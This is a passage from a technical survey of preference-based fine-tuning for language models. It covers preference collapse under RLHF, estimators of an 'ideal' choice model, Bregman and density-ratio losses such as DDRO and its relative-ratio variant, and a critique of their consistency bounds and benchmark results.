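If the reward is $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$, the RLHF optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\pi_{\text{ideal}}^{\gamma/\beta}$. Statisticians usually weaken a regulariser as data accumulate so that the estimate can converge to the truth. Yun and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for RLHF, because as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If β stays fixed, the policy still depends on the reference policy, however many comparisons are collected.

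An example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, makes both problems concrete. Suppose 51% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, and the reward model captures this exactly. These are the shares of the time that the optimal RLHF policy gives response 1, for two illustrative reference policies:

| β | Reference gives each response equally often | Reference favours response 1 by 9 to 1 |
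|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 99.8% |

In the last column, no β brings the share down to 51%. If the reference policy favoured response 2 by 9 to 1, a β of about 0.018 would give 51%, but other prompts would need different values.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme outcome *preference collapse*, because the policy gives almost no weight to the preferences of a minority nearly as large as the majority. The collapse occurs even with a perfect reward model, whereas others had blamed such skewed outputs on overfitted reward models or on using one reward to represent many people's preferences. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove it.

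To find a remedy, Xiao and colleagues ask which penalty would make the optimal policy proportional to $e^{r}$, the ideal model at γ = 1. Add some function $R(\pi(y))$ of a response's probability to its reward. At the optimum, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. If the policy is proportional to $e^{r}$, then $r$ equals $\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation,

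$$\big(\pi R(\pi)\big)'=-\log\pi+\text{constant},$$

whose solution is $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its responses are. The *matching regulariser* is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, and it makes the optimal policy reproduce the 51:49 split.

The method produced unreadable text when applied to every possible response. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues suspect this happened because so many possible responses are meaningless, and a reward model may be unreliable on them. The size of the entropy bonus supports this explanation. With a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, random text receives a bonus of up to log 50,272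 ≈ 10.8 per token, or about 540 for 50 tokens. The method therefore favours gibberish unless the reward model penalises it by a similar amount.

They then restricted the entropy bonus to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalised all others. This version reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). Because this measure is close to the quantity the method optimises, the result confirms that the regulariser works as intended but doesn't establish that people like the responses more.

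### Three estimators of the ideal model

Yun and colleagues derive three training methods from their assumption, each close to an established one.

**Preference maximum likelihood** fits the policy to the recorded choices directly. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

DPO's loss has the same form, but it divides each probability by the reference policy's and uses β where this loss has γ. In practice, Yun and colleagues also add $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, estimated on the policy's own samples, so the reference policy appears in a separate penalty instead of inside the logistic function. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) had proposed the same combination, up to the scaling of the two terms. The paper proves that if the policy is unrestricted, the loss without the penalty has a single optimum,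 proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$, and no other point where training could get stuck.

Moving the reference policy changes which pairs end up in the right order. In the earlier example, 73% of people chose a response that started with odds of 60 to 1 against it. With β = 0.5, DPO's optimum still has odds of 8 to 1 against that response. Preference maximum likelihood with γ = 0.5 and no penalty ends at 7.4 to 1 in its favour, because its optimum ignores the starting odds. But it therefore does nothing to preserve what the reference policy already does well.

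**Preference distillation** first trains a reward model $\hat r$, then replaces each recorded label with the reward model's predicted probability, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))$. The policy learns to match these probabilities under the same choice formula by minimizing the KL divergence between the two predictions. REBEL is a related method that fits differences in the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward by squared error. Distillation uses a KL divergence instead and drops the earlier policy's probabilities from the fit.

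Soft labels also reduce DPO's overfitting to single judgments. *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, sometimes while the probability of preferred responses falls to zero. Training on a reward model's predicted probability, such as 73%, instead of a single recorded win keeps the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards finite, provided the reward model has not overfitted too.

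**Reverse-KL minimisation** uses the reward model to define an estimate of the ideal model, proportional to $e^{\hat r/\gamma}$. Its normalising sum is as intractable as $Z(x)$ was for RLHF, but in the KL divergence from the policy to this estimate the sum is only a constant, so training can ignore it. With the usual penalty added, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\gamma\,H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

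where $H$ is entropy. Setting γ = 0 gives RLHF, so the entropy term is the whole difference. Setting γ = 1 and β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' matching regulariser. In general the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\;\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\;e^{\hat r/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

The entropy term flattens the reference policy, which raises the probability of responses that the policy rarely gave. The target depends on the reference policy unless β is zero.

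### What the 1/n bound contains

For preference maximum likelihood without the penalty, Yun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,\hat\pi\big)\;\le\;K\cdot\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\hat\pi$ is the fitted policy and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the ideal model. The coefficient $C_\Pi$ measures coverage by bounding how much larger the squared error in a candidate's log-probabilities can be on the ideal model's responses than on the responses in the data, after centring both sets of log-probabilities. The factor 1/γ² appears because a small γ makes choices less sensitive to the ideal probabilities, so each choice gives less information about them. The constant $K$ depends on γ and on $R$, which limits how far any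 response's log-probability can be from the average in the data.

The proof goes in four steps:

1. Maximum likelihood predicts people's choices with a mean squared error of at most 4 log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, that is a typical error of about 8 percentage points.
2. Accurate choice probabilities imply accurate differences in log-probability, at a cost that grows exponentially in γR, because the logistic function is flat at its ends.
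3. The coverage coefficient carries this accuracy over from the responses in the data to those of the ideal model.
4. A KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors, so a squared error of order 1/n gives a divergence of order 1/n.

This rate is consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of classical estimation. The error in the log-probabilities still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the divergence scales with the square of that error. A cruder argument that missed the square would give only $1/\sqrt n$ for the divergence.

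The weak point is $K$, which grows roughly like $e^{(8+4\gamma)R}$. Even with R = 1, where no response is more than about seven times as likely as another, $K$ exceeds 40,000 at γ = 0.5. A sensible sentence and a scrambled one can easily differ by 100 in log-probability, so R must be at least 50 and $K$ exceeds $e^{400}$. The theorem establishes consistency under its assumptions, but it gives no useful estimate of how many comparisons a language model needs. Yun and colleagues list the exponential dependence on R as something to improve.

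Their bound for reverse-KL minimisation splits the cost in two. Leaving out constants that depend on R and γ, it is

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $C_{\mathcal R}$ is the coverage coefficient for the policies that those reward models define. The candidate policies must include all of these. Coverage now multiplies only the complexity of the reward models. Suppose log|Π| is 1,000, log|𝓡| is 100, both coverage coefficients are 50 and γ is 1. Ignoring δ and the constants, the bound for preference maximum likelihood is 50,000/n, while this one is 6,000/n.

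The advantage arises because only the reward model has to learn from the recorded responses. The policy then trains on its own responses, so poor coverage in the data doesn't affect learning a second time. Preference distillation lacks this advantage because its policy learns from pairs drawn from a fixed distribution, though drawing them from a strong reference policy improves its bound. Yun and colleagues present this difference as the reason RLHF tends to outperform DPO.

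This reason is plausible, but comparing two upper bounds cannot prove it, since the looser bound may be further from the true value. The argument also assumes that the reward class is much smaller than the policy class but still contains the correct reward. And it assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the policy stage, which in practice is the computationally demanding and unstable part of RLHF. A later section covers other analyses that compare the two methods without assuming an ideal distribution.

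### The simulation and the language-model tests

To demonstrate RLHF's inconsistency, Yun and colleagues simulated ten prompts with ten responses each. They drew the ideal model and the reference policy at random, generated choices with γ = 0.5, and increased the number of comparisons from 32 to 65,536. They used the best β for each method at every sample size. The divergence from the ideal model kept falling towards zero under reverse-KL minimisation, but levelled off above zero under RLHF.

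The formulas predict this result, since no β removes the reference policy from RLHF's optimum. They don't explain the size of the remaining error, because both distributions were almost uniform and RLHF's error floor should therefore be only about 0.005. The simulation also drew its choices from the framework's own model and gave the method under test the correct γ. RLHF is designed to approach π\*, so its failure to reach a different target doesn't mean it malfunctioned.

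The first language-model test was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones on 600 test examples, and the table shows the average win rate over three training runs.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |
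| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Each new method beats the existing method it is related to by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With 600 examples, the standard error of a single run's win rate is 1.5 to 2 points, so most of these gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Reverse-KL minimisation also ran with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, where its target keeps the reference policy raised to the power 5/6, so it remained very close to ordinary RLHF.

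The difference between the first two methods and the other four is far larger, and it fits the theory's explanation of why a reward model helps. But the other four also trained for much longer, about two and a half days on four GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO and six for preference maximum likelihood.

Preference maximum likelihood also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 31 instead of 64 on the smaller model. Yun and colleagues attribute this to its separate penalty, but that penalty had a weight of only 0.00001. The method also made an eighth as many updates as DPO, at a third of the learning rate, and these differences probably mattered more.

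In the chat test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on two sets of prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| REBEL | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Preference distillation | 54.5% | 41.9% |

The 8.5-point gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is the framework's best result. Preference maximum likelihood achieved it without the KL penalty, so only the starting point and the short training run kept the policy near the reference. On Arena-Hard, the two methods without a reward model scored higher than the two with one, the reverse of the order in the summarisation test. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 8.32 and preference maximum likelihood scored 8.30.

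### Does preferring a response mean it should be given more often?

The comparisons don't justify the step from "people choose this response more often" to "a model should give it that much more often". Suppose a question has one correct answer, and 90% of people choose it over a wrong one because the other 10% are mistaken. With γ = 1, the "ideal" model reproduces the annotators' mistakes and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. For such a prompt, a developer wants a policy that always gives the favoured answer. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for matching only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste.

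A smaller γ reduces the errors. At γ = 0.5, the wrong answer appears about 1% of the time. But the same γ applies to every prompt, so a smaller γ also exaggerates differences of opinion. Preference maximum likelihood used γ = 0.01 in the summarisation test. At that value, the ideal model turns a 51:49 split into 98:2, which means the target itself has preference collapse.

Suppose people are evenly divided between two equally good styles, one brief and one detailed. The ideal model uses each style half the time at any γ, while the RLHF optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio. If the reference strongly favours brief answers, matching the split adds variety but doesn't satisfy more people, since any mixture suits half of them on average. When 60% prefer brief answers, always answering briefly suits 60% of users, while matching the split suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Matching has a clearer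 purpose when someone uses the model's outputs to estimate how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would choose a vegan dish over a spicy meat one.

The even split depends on counting each style as one response, but the framework assigns probabilities to exact strings of text. If a detailed answer can be worded in 1,000 ways and a brief one in 10, and people like all 1,010 equally, the ideal model gives a detailed answer 99% of the time.

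The same counting problem distorts the choice model when the ideal is a realistic language model. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on long sentences only and used it as a simulated annotator with γ = 1. It almost never produced short sentences but preferred them to long ones 97% of the time, because every extra token lowers a sentence's probability. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reduced that rate to 5%. A small γ also weakens the effect. If 50 extra tokens lower the log-probability by 50, then at γ = 0.01 the annotator prefers the shorter response 62% of the time.

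Pooling people with different tastes causes trouble here, as it did for Bradley–Terry rewards. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A model fitted to their pooled choices learned to produce lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. In this small simulation, they separated the two tastes without knowing which annotator made each choice, but the same approach failed with language models.

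## Can estimating a density ratio replace a model of human choice?

Density-ratio estimation can replace a model of human choice, but only by adding an assumption about where the responses came from. Given separate collections of accepted and rejected responses, a method can learn the distribution of accepted ones without the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee then requires that the reference policy produced those responses and that people accepted the same share of them for every prompt, a condition real datasets often don't meet.

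### Learning a ratio without learning either distribution

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Let $p_+$ be the distribution of responses that people accept, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let $p_-$ be the distribution of responses that people reject, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The density ratio $p_-/p_+$ is then about 0.14 for response 1, 1.5 for response 2 and 6 for response 3.

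One could estimate both distributions and divide, but a small error in the denominator can ruin the result. If the estimate of response 3's accepted probability is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the ratio doubles to 12. A classifier avoids the division. Mix equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses and train the classifier to tell which collection each came from. Copies of response 3 come from the rejected collection six times out of seven, so the odds are 6 to 1, which is the ratio itself. If $g$ is the estimated ratio, the classifier's logistic loss is

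$$\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[\log(1+g)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_-}\big[\log(1+1/g)\big].$$

Many other losses have the same minimum, and the *Bregman divergence* generates them. Take a strictly convex function $f$, whose graph curves upwards, and draw its tangent at the estimate $v$. The divergence is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the true value $u$:

$$B_f(u\,\|\,v)=f(u)-f(v)-f'(v)(u-v).$$

It is zero only when $u=v$. With $f(t)=t^2$ it is the squared error $(u-v)^2$.

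The true ratio is unknown, but samples are enough to minimise the average divergence from it. Average over accepted responses. Apart from a constant, the true ratio appears only in the term $f'(g)\,p_-/p_+$, and averaging under $p_+$ cancels the denominator. What remains is an average of $f'(g)$ over rejected responses, so the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[f'(g)\,g-f(g)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_-}\big[f'(g)\big].$$

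Choosing $f(t)=t\log t-(1+t)\log(1+t)$ gives the logistic loss. Squared error gives $\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[g^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[g]$, which for response 3 is $0.1g^2-1.2g$, lowest at $g=6$.

### Bregman Preference Optimization: one target, many losses

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, apply this idea to preference pairs. Their data ratio is the odds against the recorded winner, and their model ratio is the same odds according to the policy:

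$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)},\qquad R_\theta=e^{-(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l))}.$$

If people choose the winner 73% of the time, the data ratio is 0.37. Swapping the winner and loser turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, so each record can supply both averages in the Bregman loss. The loss on a record is therefore

$$f'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-f(R_\theta)-f'(1/R_\theta).$$

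Half of the logistic $f$ gives $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is the DPO loss. The function $t\log t-t$ gives $R_\theta+\log R_\theta$, and squared error gives $R_\theta^2-2/R_\theta$ plus a constant. Kim and colleagues call the family Bregman Preference Optimization, and a later section covers Bregman Safety Optimization, a safety method based on it.

Every loss in the family provably has the same optimum as DPO if the policy is unrestricted and every pair can occur. This is because the divergence reaches zero only when the two ratios agree on every pair, and those ratios determine the policy. But the ratios can agree on every pair only if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the method fits the policy differently but keeps the same model of human choice.

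The losses differ in how much each pair affects training. Kim and colleagues propose a family of losses with a parameter λ, scaled so that each loss starts training with the same gradient as DPO. The table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the winner's lead in implicit reward.

| Loss | $R_\theta=10$ (loser ahead) | $R_\theta=1$ (start) | $R_\theta=0.1$ (winner ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
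| DPO | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| λ = −0.5 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| λ = 0 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| λ = 1 (squared error) | 25.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

With λ = 1, a pair gains influence on training once the winner is well ahead, unlike under DPO. If each pair has only one label, no opposite labels counteract this effect, and the loss can fall without limit for any λ ≥ 0. Kim and colleagues saw very large gradients when $R_\theta$ was small and kept it from falling below a floor, such as 0.01.

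The choice of loss also affects the estimate when the policy is limited. In the earlier example with three responses and one parameter, comparison counts of 10:1:1 give θ = 0.040 under DPO and θ = 0.032 under squared error. Both estimates are positive, but the correct sign is negative.

In a dialogue test with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO. The test used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The new method's answers were also more varied. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing DPO's loss with the new one raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%. The best result, 55.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, came from applying the new loss to SimPO, a variant that uses length-averaged log-probabilities and no reference policy. SimPO alone scored 53.7% and DPO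 48.2%. Because SimPO has a different target, the theorem about DPO's optimum does not apply to the 55.9% result.

### Direct Density Ratio Optimization: learning from accepted and rejected responses

Users often rate one response as good or bad instead of comparing two. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use such labels to learn $p_+$, the distribution of accepted responses. They assume that the reference policy wrote all the responses and that people accepted a fraction α of them:

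$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\,p_+ +(1-\alpha)\,p_-.$$

Dividing by $p_+$ and rearranging gives the density ratio in terms of the reference policy:

$$\frac{p_-}{p_+}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p_+}-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $p_+$. The right-hand side becomes a model of the ratio, $g_\theta$, which one can fit with any Bregman loss. When $g_\theta$ equals the true ratio, $\pi_\theta$ equals $p_+$. With α = 0.5, the example looks like this:

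| Response | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $p_-/p_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 6 |

For response 3, the formula gives 2 × 0.35/0.1 − 1 = 6, as it should. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $g_\theta$ is 1 for every response.

Write ρ for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At α = 0.5 the logistic loss is, up to a constant,

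$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\log\rho]-\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[\log(2-\rho)].$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The second fits the rest of the reference policy, $2\pi_{\text{ref}}-\pi_\theta$, to the rejected responses. DPO only lowers the probability of a rejected response relative to the accepted response it is paired with, whereas this loss also fits how often each response is rejected.

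Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the fitted policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p_+}(\hat\pi-p_+)^2\Big]\le\frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2m^2\mu}\Big[4L\,(\mathfrak{R}_{n_+}+\mathfrak{R}_{n_-})+\inf_\theta B(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the smallest positive probability in $p_+$, $μ$ is the least curvature of $f$, and $L$ bounds how quickly the loss can change. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the candidate policies can fit random noise on $n$ samples, and usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The last term is the misfit of the best candidate, which is zero under realizability. The theorem assumes that the ratio stays within a bounded interval for every candidate policy. Under these conditions the method is consistent.

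Consistency for this target is a weak guarantee, because supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone also converges to $p_+$ under realizability, without any assumption about the reference policy. Rejected responses can make learning more efficient, but the theorem doesn't compare the two methods. The bound is also loose. The factor $1/m^2$ is only 100 in the example, but a long text can easily have a probability of $e^{-100}$, which makes the factor $e^{200}$.

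### Does the method need no preference model?

Higuchi and Suzuki say that the result holds whatever the structure of people's preferences, which is largely true for judgments of single responses. In the example, people accept response 1 about 88% of the time, response 2 40% and response 3 14%. Any other acceptance probabilities would also define a valid $p_+$, and no link function restricts them.

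The constant α is much more restrictive. People accept most answers to an easy question and few answers to a hard one. Suppose $p_+$ and $p_-$ stay as they are but the true acceptance rate varies, while the method uses α = 0.5 throughout. With unlimited data and one accepted and one rejected response for each prompt, the logistic loss leads to these policies:

| True acceptance rate | Reference policy | Learned policy |
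|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22, 0.28, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.58, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.04 |

The target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in every row. On the hard prompt, the probability of response 1 can never reach 0.44, because people occasionally reject it and the loss on a rejected response goes to infinity as its probability approaches twice the reference value. More data would not correct either error.

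The mixture also has to describe the actual reference policy. At α = 0.5, it implies that no response is more than twice as common among accepted responses as under the reference policy. When other models wrote the responses, as in UltraFeedback, an accepted response can be far more common in the data than this limit allows.

Higuchi and Suzuki argue against Bradley–Terry using a cycle of preferences like the earlier 70% example. If a developer splits its comparisons into winners and losers, their method avoids the contradiction because the split discards the information about which response beat which. When each pair is equally common, every response appears equally often in both collections. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, so the policy learns nothing from the cycle, as with DPO.

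### Gradient spikes and a changed loss

In preliminary runs, Higuchi and Suzuki found sudden spikes in the gradient. The formula for α = 0.5 shows one way they can arise. For a rejected response, the gradient with respect to its log-probability is $\rho/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. The gradient is 1 at the start, 19 when $\rho = 1.9$, and 199 when $\rho = 1.99$. Training should make rejected responses less likely, but raising the probability of an accepted response can also raise the probability of a similar rejected one.

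To prevent the spikes, they pass the loss on each response through the function $\log\sigma$, which flattens large values. They also leave the penalty for departing from the reference policy out of the gradient. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency theorem does not cover the changed loss. In the example, even with unlimited data, the changed loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 instead of the target's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Response 3 therefore gets zero probability, although people accept it 14% of the time.

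The published results come from this changed version. Higuchi and Suzuki split UltraFeedback pairs into separate responses and compared the method with DPO, which kept the pairs. With LLaMA 7B, the method won 59.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 55.6%. With the three Pythia models, it led by 6 to 8 points. The two methods were about equal on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad exam.

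On data with single labels, the main competitor was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), whose loss comes from a psychological theory of gains and losses. KTO's win rate on AlpacaEval was 14 to 15 points higher for all four models, which Higuchi and Suzuki understate as a slight advantage. Their method did better on factual accuracy (21.9% against 17.0% on TruthfulQA for LLaMA 7B) and on GSM8K (9.9% against 5.9%).

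### A ratio that cannot diverge

Takahashi and colleagues trace the instability to the ratio $p_-/p_+$, which has no upper limit. If response 3's accepted probability fell from 0.1 to 0.001, its ratio would rise from 6 to 600. They estimate a *relative density ratio* instead, with the whole mixture in the denominator:

$$\frac{p_+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{p_+}{\alpha\,p_+ +(1-\alpha)\,p_-}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

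The bound holds because the denominator is always at least $\alpha\,p_+$. In the example, the values are 1.75, 0.80 and 0.29, all below the limit of 2. The model of this ratio is $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Fitting the ratio $\rho$ requires averages over $p_+$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the mixture assumption lets us write the averages over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as averages over the labelled data. With the logistic loss, an accepted response contributes $(1+\alpha)\log(1+\rho)-\log\rho$ and a rejected one contributes $(1-\alpha)\log(1+\rho)$. The weight on each response's log-probability gradient now stays between −1 and 1. The loss on an accepted response raises its probability until $\rho$ reaches $1/\alpha$ and lowers it beyond that point. Takahashi and colleagues therefore drop the separate KL penalty and use $\alpha$ to control how far the policy moves. However, the policy converges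 to $p_+$ only if $\alpha$ is also the true acceptance rate.

The new theorem bounds the same squared error by

$$\frac{2}{\alpha\mu}\Big[4L'\big(\alpha\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_+}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_-}\big)+\inf_\theta B(\theta)\Big].$$

The rate is still $1/\sqrt n$, but the factor $1/m^2$ is gone. In the example, the coefficient in front falls from 200/μ to 4/μ. The constant $L'$ depends on the largest true ratio, which is now at most $1/\alpha$.

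The published proof overstates this improvement. It limits how quickly the loss changes with the ratio ρ, but uses the complexity of the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ rather than of the ratios. A change of 0.01 in a response's probability changes its ratio by 0.01 divided by the reference probability. The bound should therefore include one over the smallest reference probability, or use the complexity of the ratios. The missing factor is 4 in the example, but enormous for text. The logistic loss also changes arbitrarily fast as ρ approaches zero, so the theorem needs a lower limit on ρ as well. With a finite set of responses, the method is still consistent after these repairs, but the bound again depends on small probabilities.

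Both theorems also measure error in a way that is not very informative for text. If neither policy gives any response a probability above one in a million, the squared error is below $10^{-12}$ before training begins, even if the policies are very different.

The experiments give the new method more support than the bound does. Takahashi and colleagues trained four models three times each and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B:

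| Method | One label per prompt | Pairs split into single labels |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| Direct Density Ratio Optimization | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| Relative density ratio | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| DPO, using the original pairs | – | 16.0% |

The relative ratio helped on the first dataset and made no clear difference on the second. DPO was well ahead on the second dataset for the two smaller Qwen models; on the 3B model, it reached 12.4% against 8.8%. Takahashi and colleagues also found that the older method moved both accepted and rejected responses much further from the reference policy, as expected from a loss that overshoots its target.

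The paper notes that acceptance rates can vary between prompts and suggests estimating α separately for each. On the first dataset, the relative method beat the older one at every α tested, so its advantage there did not depend on choosing the right value.

### RLHF as imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF already imitates the preferred responses. Start with a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ and choose the reward $r$ that makes the preferred responses most likely. The loss on a preferred response is

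$$-r(x,y_w)+\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Replacing the sum over all responses with an equal mixture of the two in the pair gives the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning at β = 1 then brings the trained policy as close as possible to the imitating policy. If each rejected response is a sample from the reference policy, the DPO loss also estimates a density ratio, so the same explanation applies to DPO.

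That condition determines whether the methods imitate the accepted responses. If the rejected responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, independently of the preferred ones, the estimated reward is $\log(p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the optimal policy at β = 1 is $p_+$. If they come from $p_-$, the reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Pukdee and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry holds in this second case if the preferred and rejected responses are independent. The optimal policy for the example then has probabilities 0.93, 0.06 and 0.02, which exaggerates people's preferences instead of imitating the accepted responses.

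The proposed method, direct imitation learning, estimates $p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a squared-error Bregman loss, but it also uses rejected responses in place of reference samples. In the example, its exact optimum would always give response 1. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues say they made this substitution to lower the probability of rejected responses and because it worked.

Direct imitation learning worked well on mathematics. Llama-3-8B solved 46.3% of GSM8K problems before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after direct imitation learning. For Mistral-7B the figures were 28.1%, 21.8% and 32.2%, though KTO reached 36.6%. Direct imitation learning also reduced the probability of preferred responses less than DPO did, which may explain the gain.

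### Training losses as measures of separation

A result from 2025, which Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) summarise in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, treats the loss as a measure of how far apart the accepted and rejected responses are. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function of the ratio $p_+/p_-$ over $p_-$. For a suitable increasing function $k$, the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[k(h_\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_-}\big[f^*(k(h_\pi))\big]$$

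has minus the divergence as its lowest value, where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The equality requires the implicit reward to be free to take any value. This generally takes an extra constant for each prompt, which does not cancel here as it does in DPO.

In this account, KTO estimates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and equals 0.6 in the example. Estimating this distance requires knowing only whether each ratio is above or below 1, so the loss favours always giving response 1. A version based on KL divergence preserves the size of the ratios.

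*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends the approach to rankings of several responses. It proves that the implicit rewards follow the true order if the weights make higher-ranked responses count as preferred more often. As with the earlier 60-to-1 pair, the policy's probabilities follow that order only if β is small enough to overcome the reference policy's bias.

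f-GRPO applies the idea to scored responses, such as mathematics answers that a program can check. It samples responses from the current policy and treats those with above-average scores as accepted. Haldar, Mei and colleagues prove that the average reward then exceeds the reference policy's and, for suitable choices of $k$, rises each round towards the maximum. The proof assumes unlimited samples for each prompt and exact minimisation in every round.

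## Can the policy be learned when the link function, the reward model or the labels are wrong?

A method can still learn the right policy when the link function, the reward model or the labels are wrong, provided that other assumptions hold. An unknown link function doesn't prevent this if the function is the same for every prompt, nor does a wrong preference model if the developer knows how likely each response was to enter the data. Developers can correct random label errors if they know the error rate, but they can only limit the damage from errors that an attacker chose.

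### A wrong link function distorts the size of rewards

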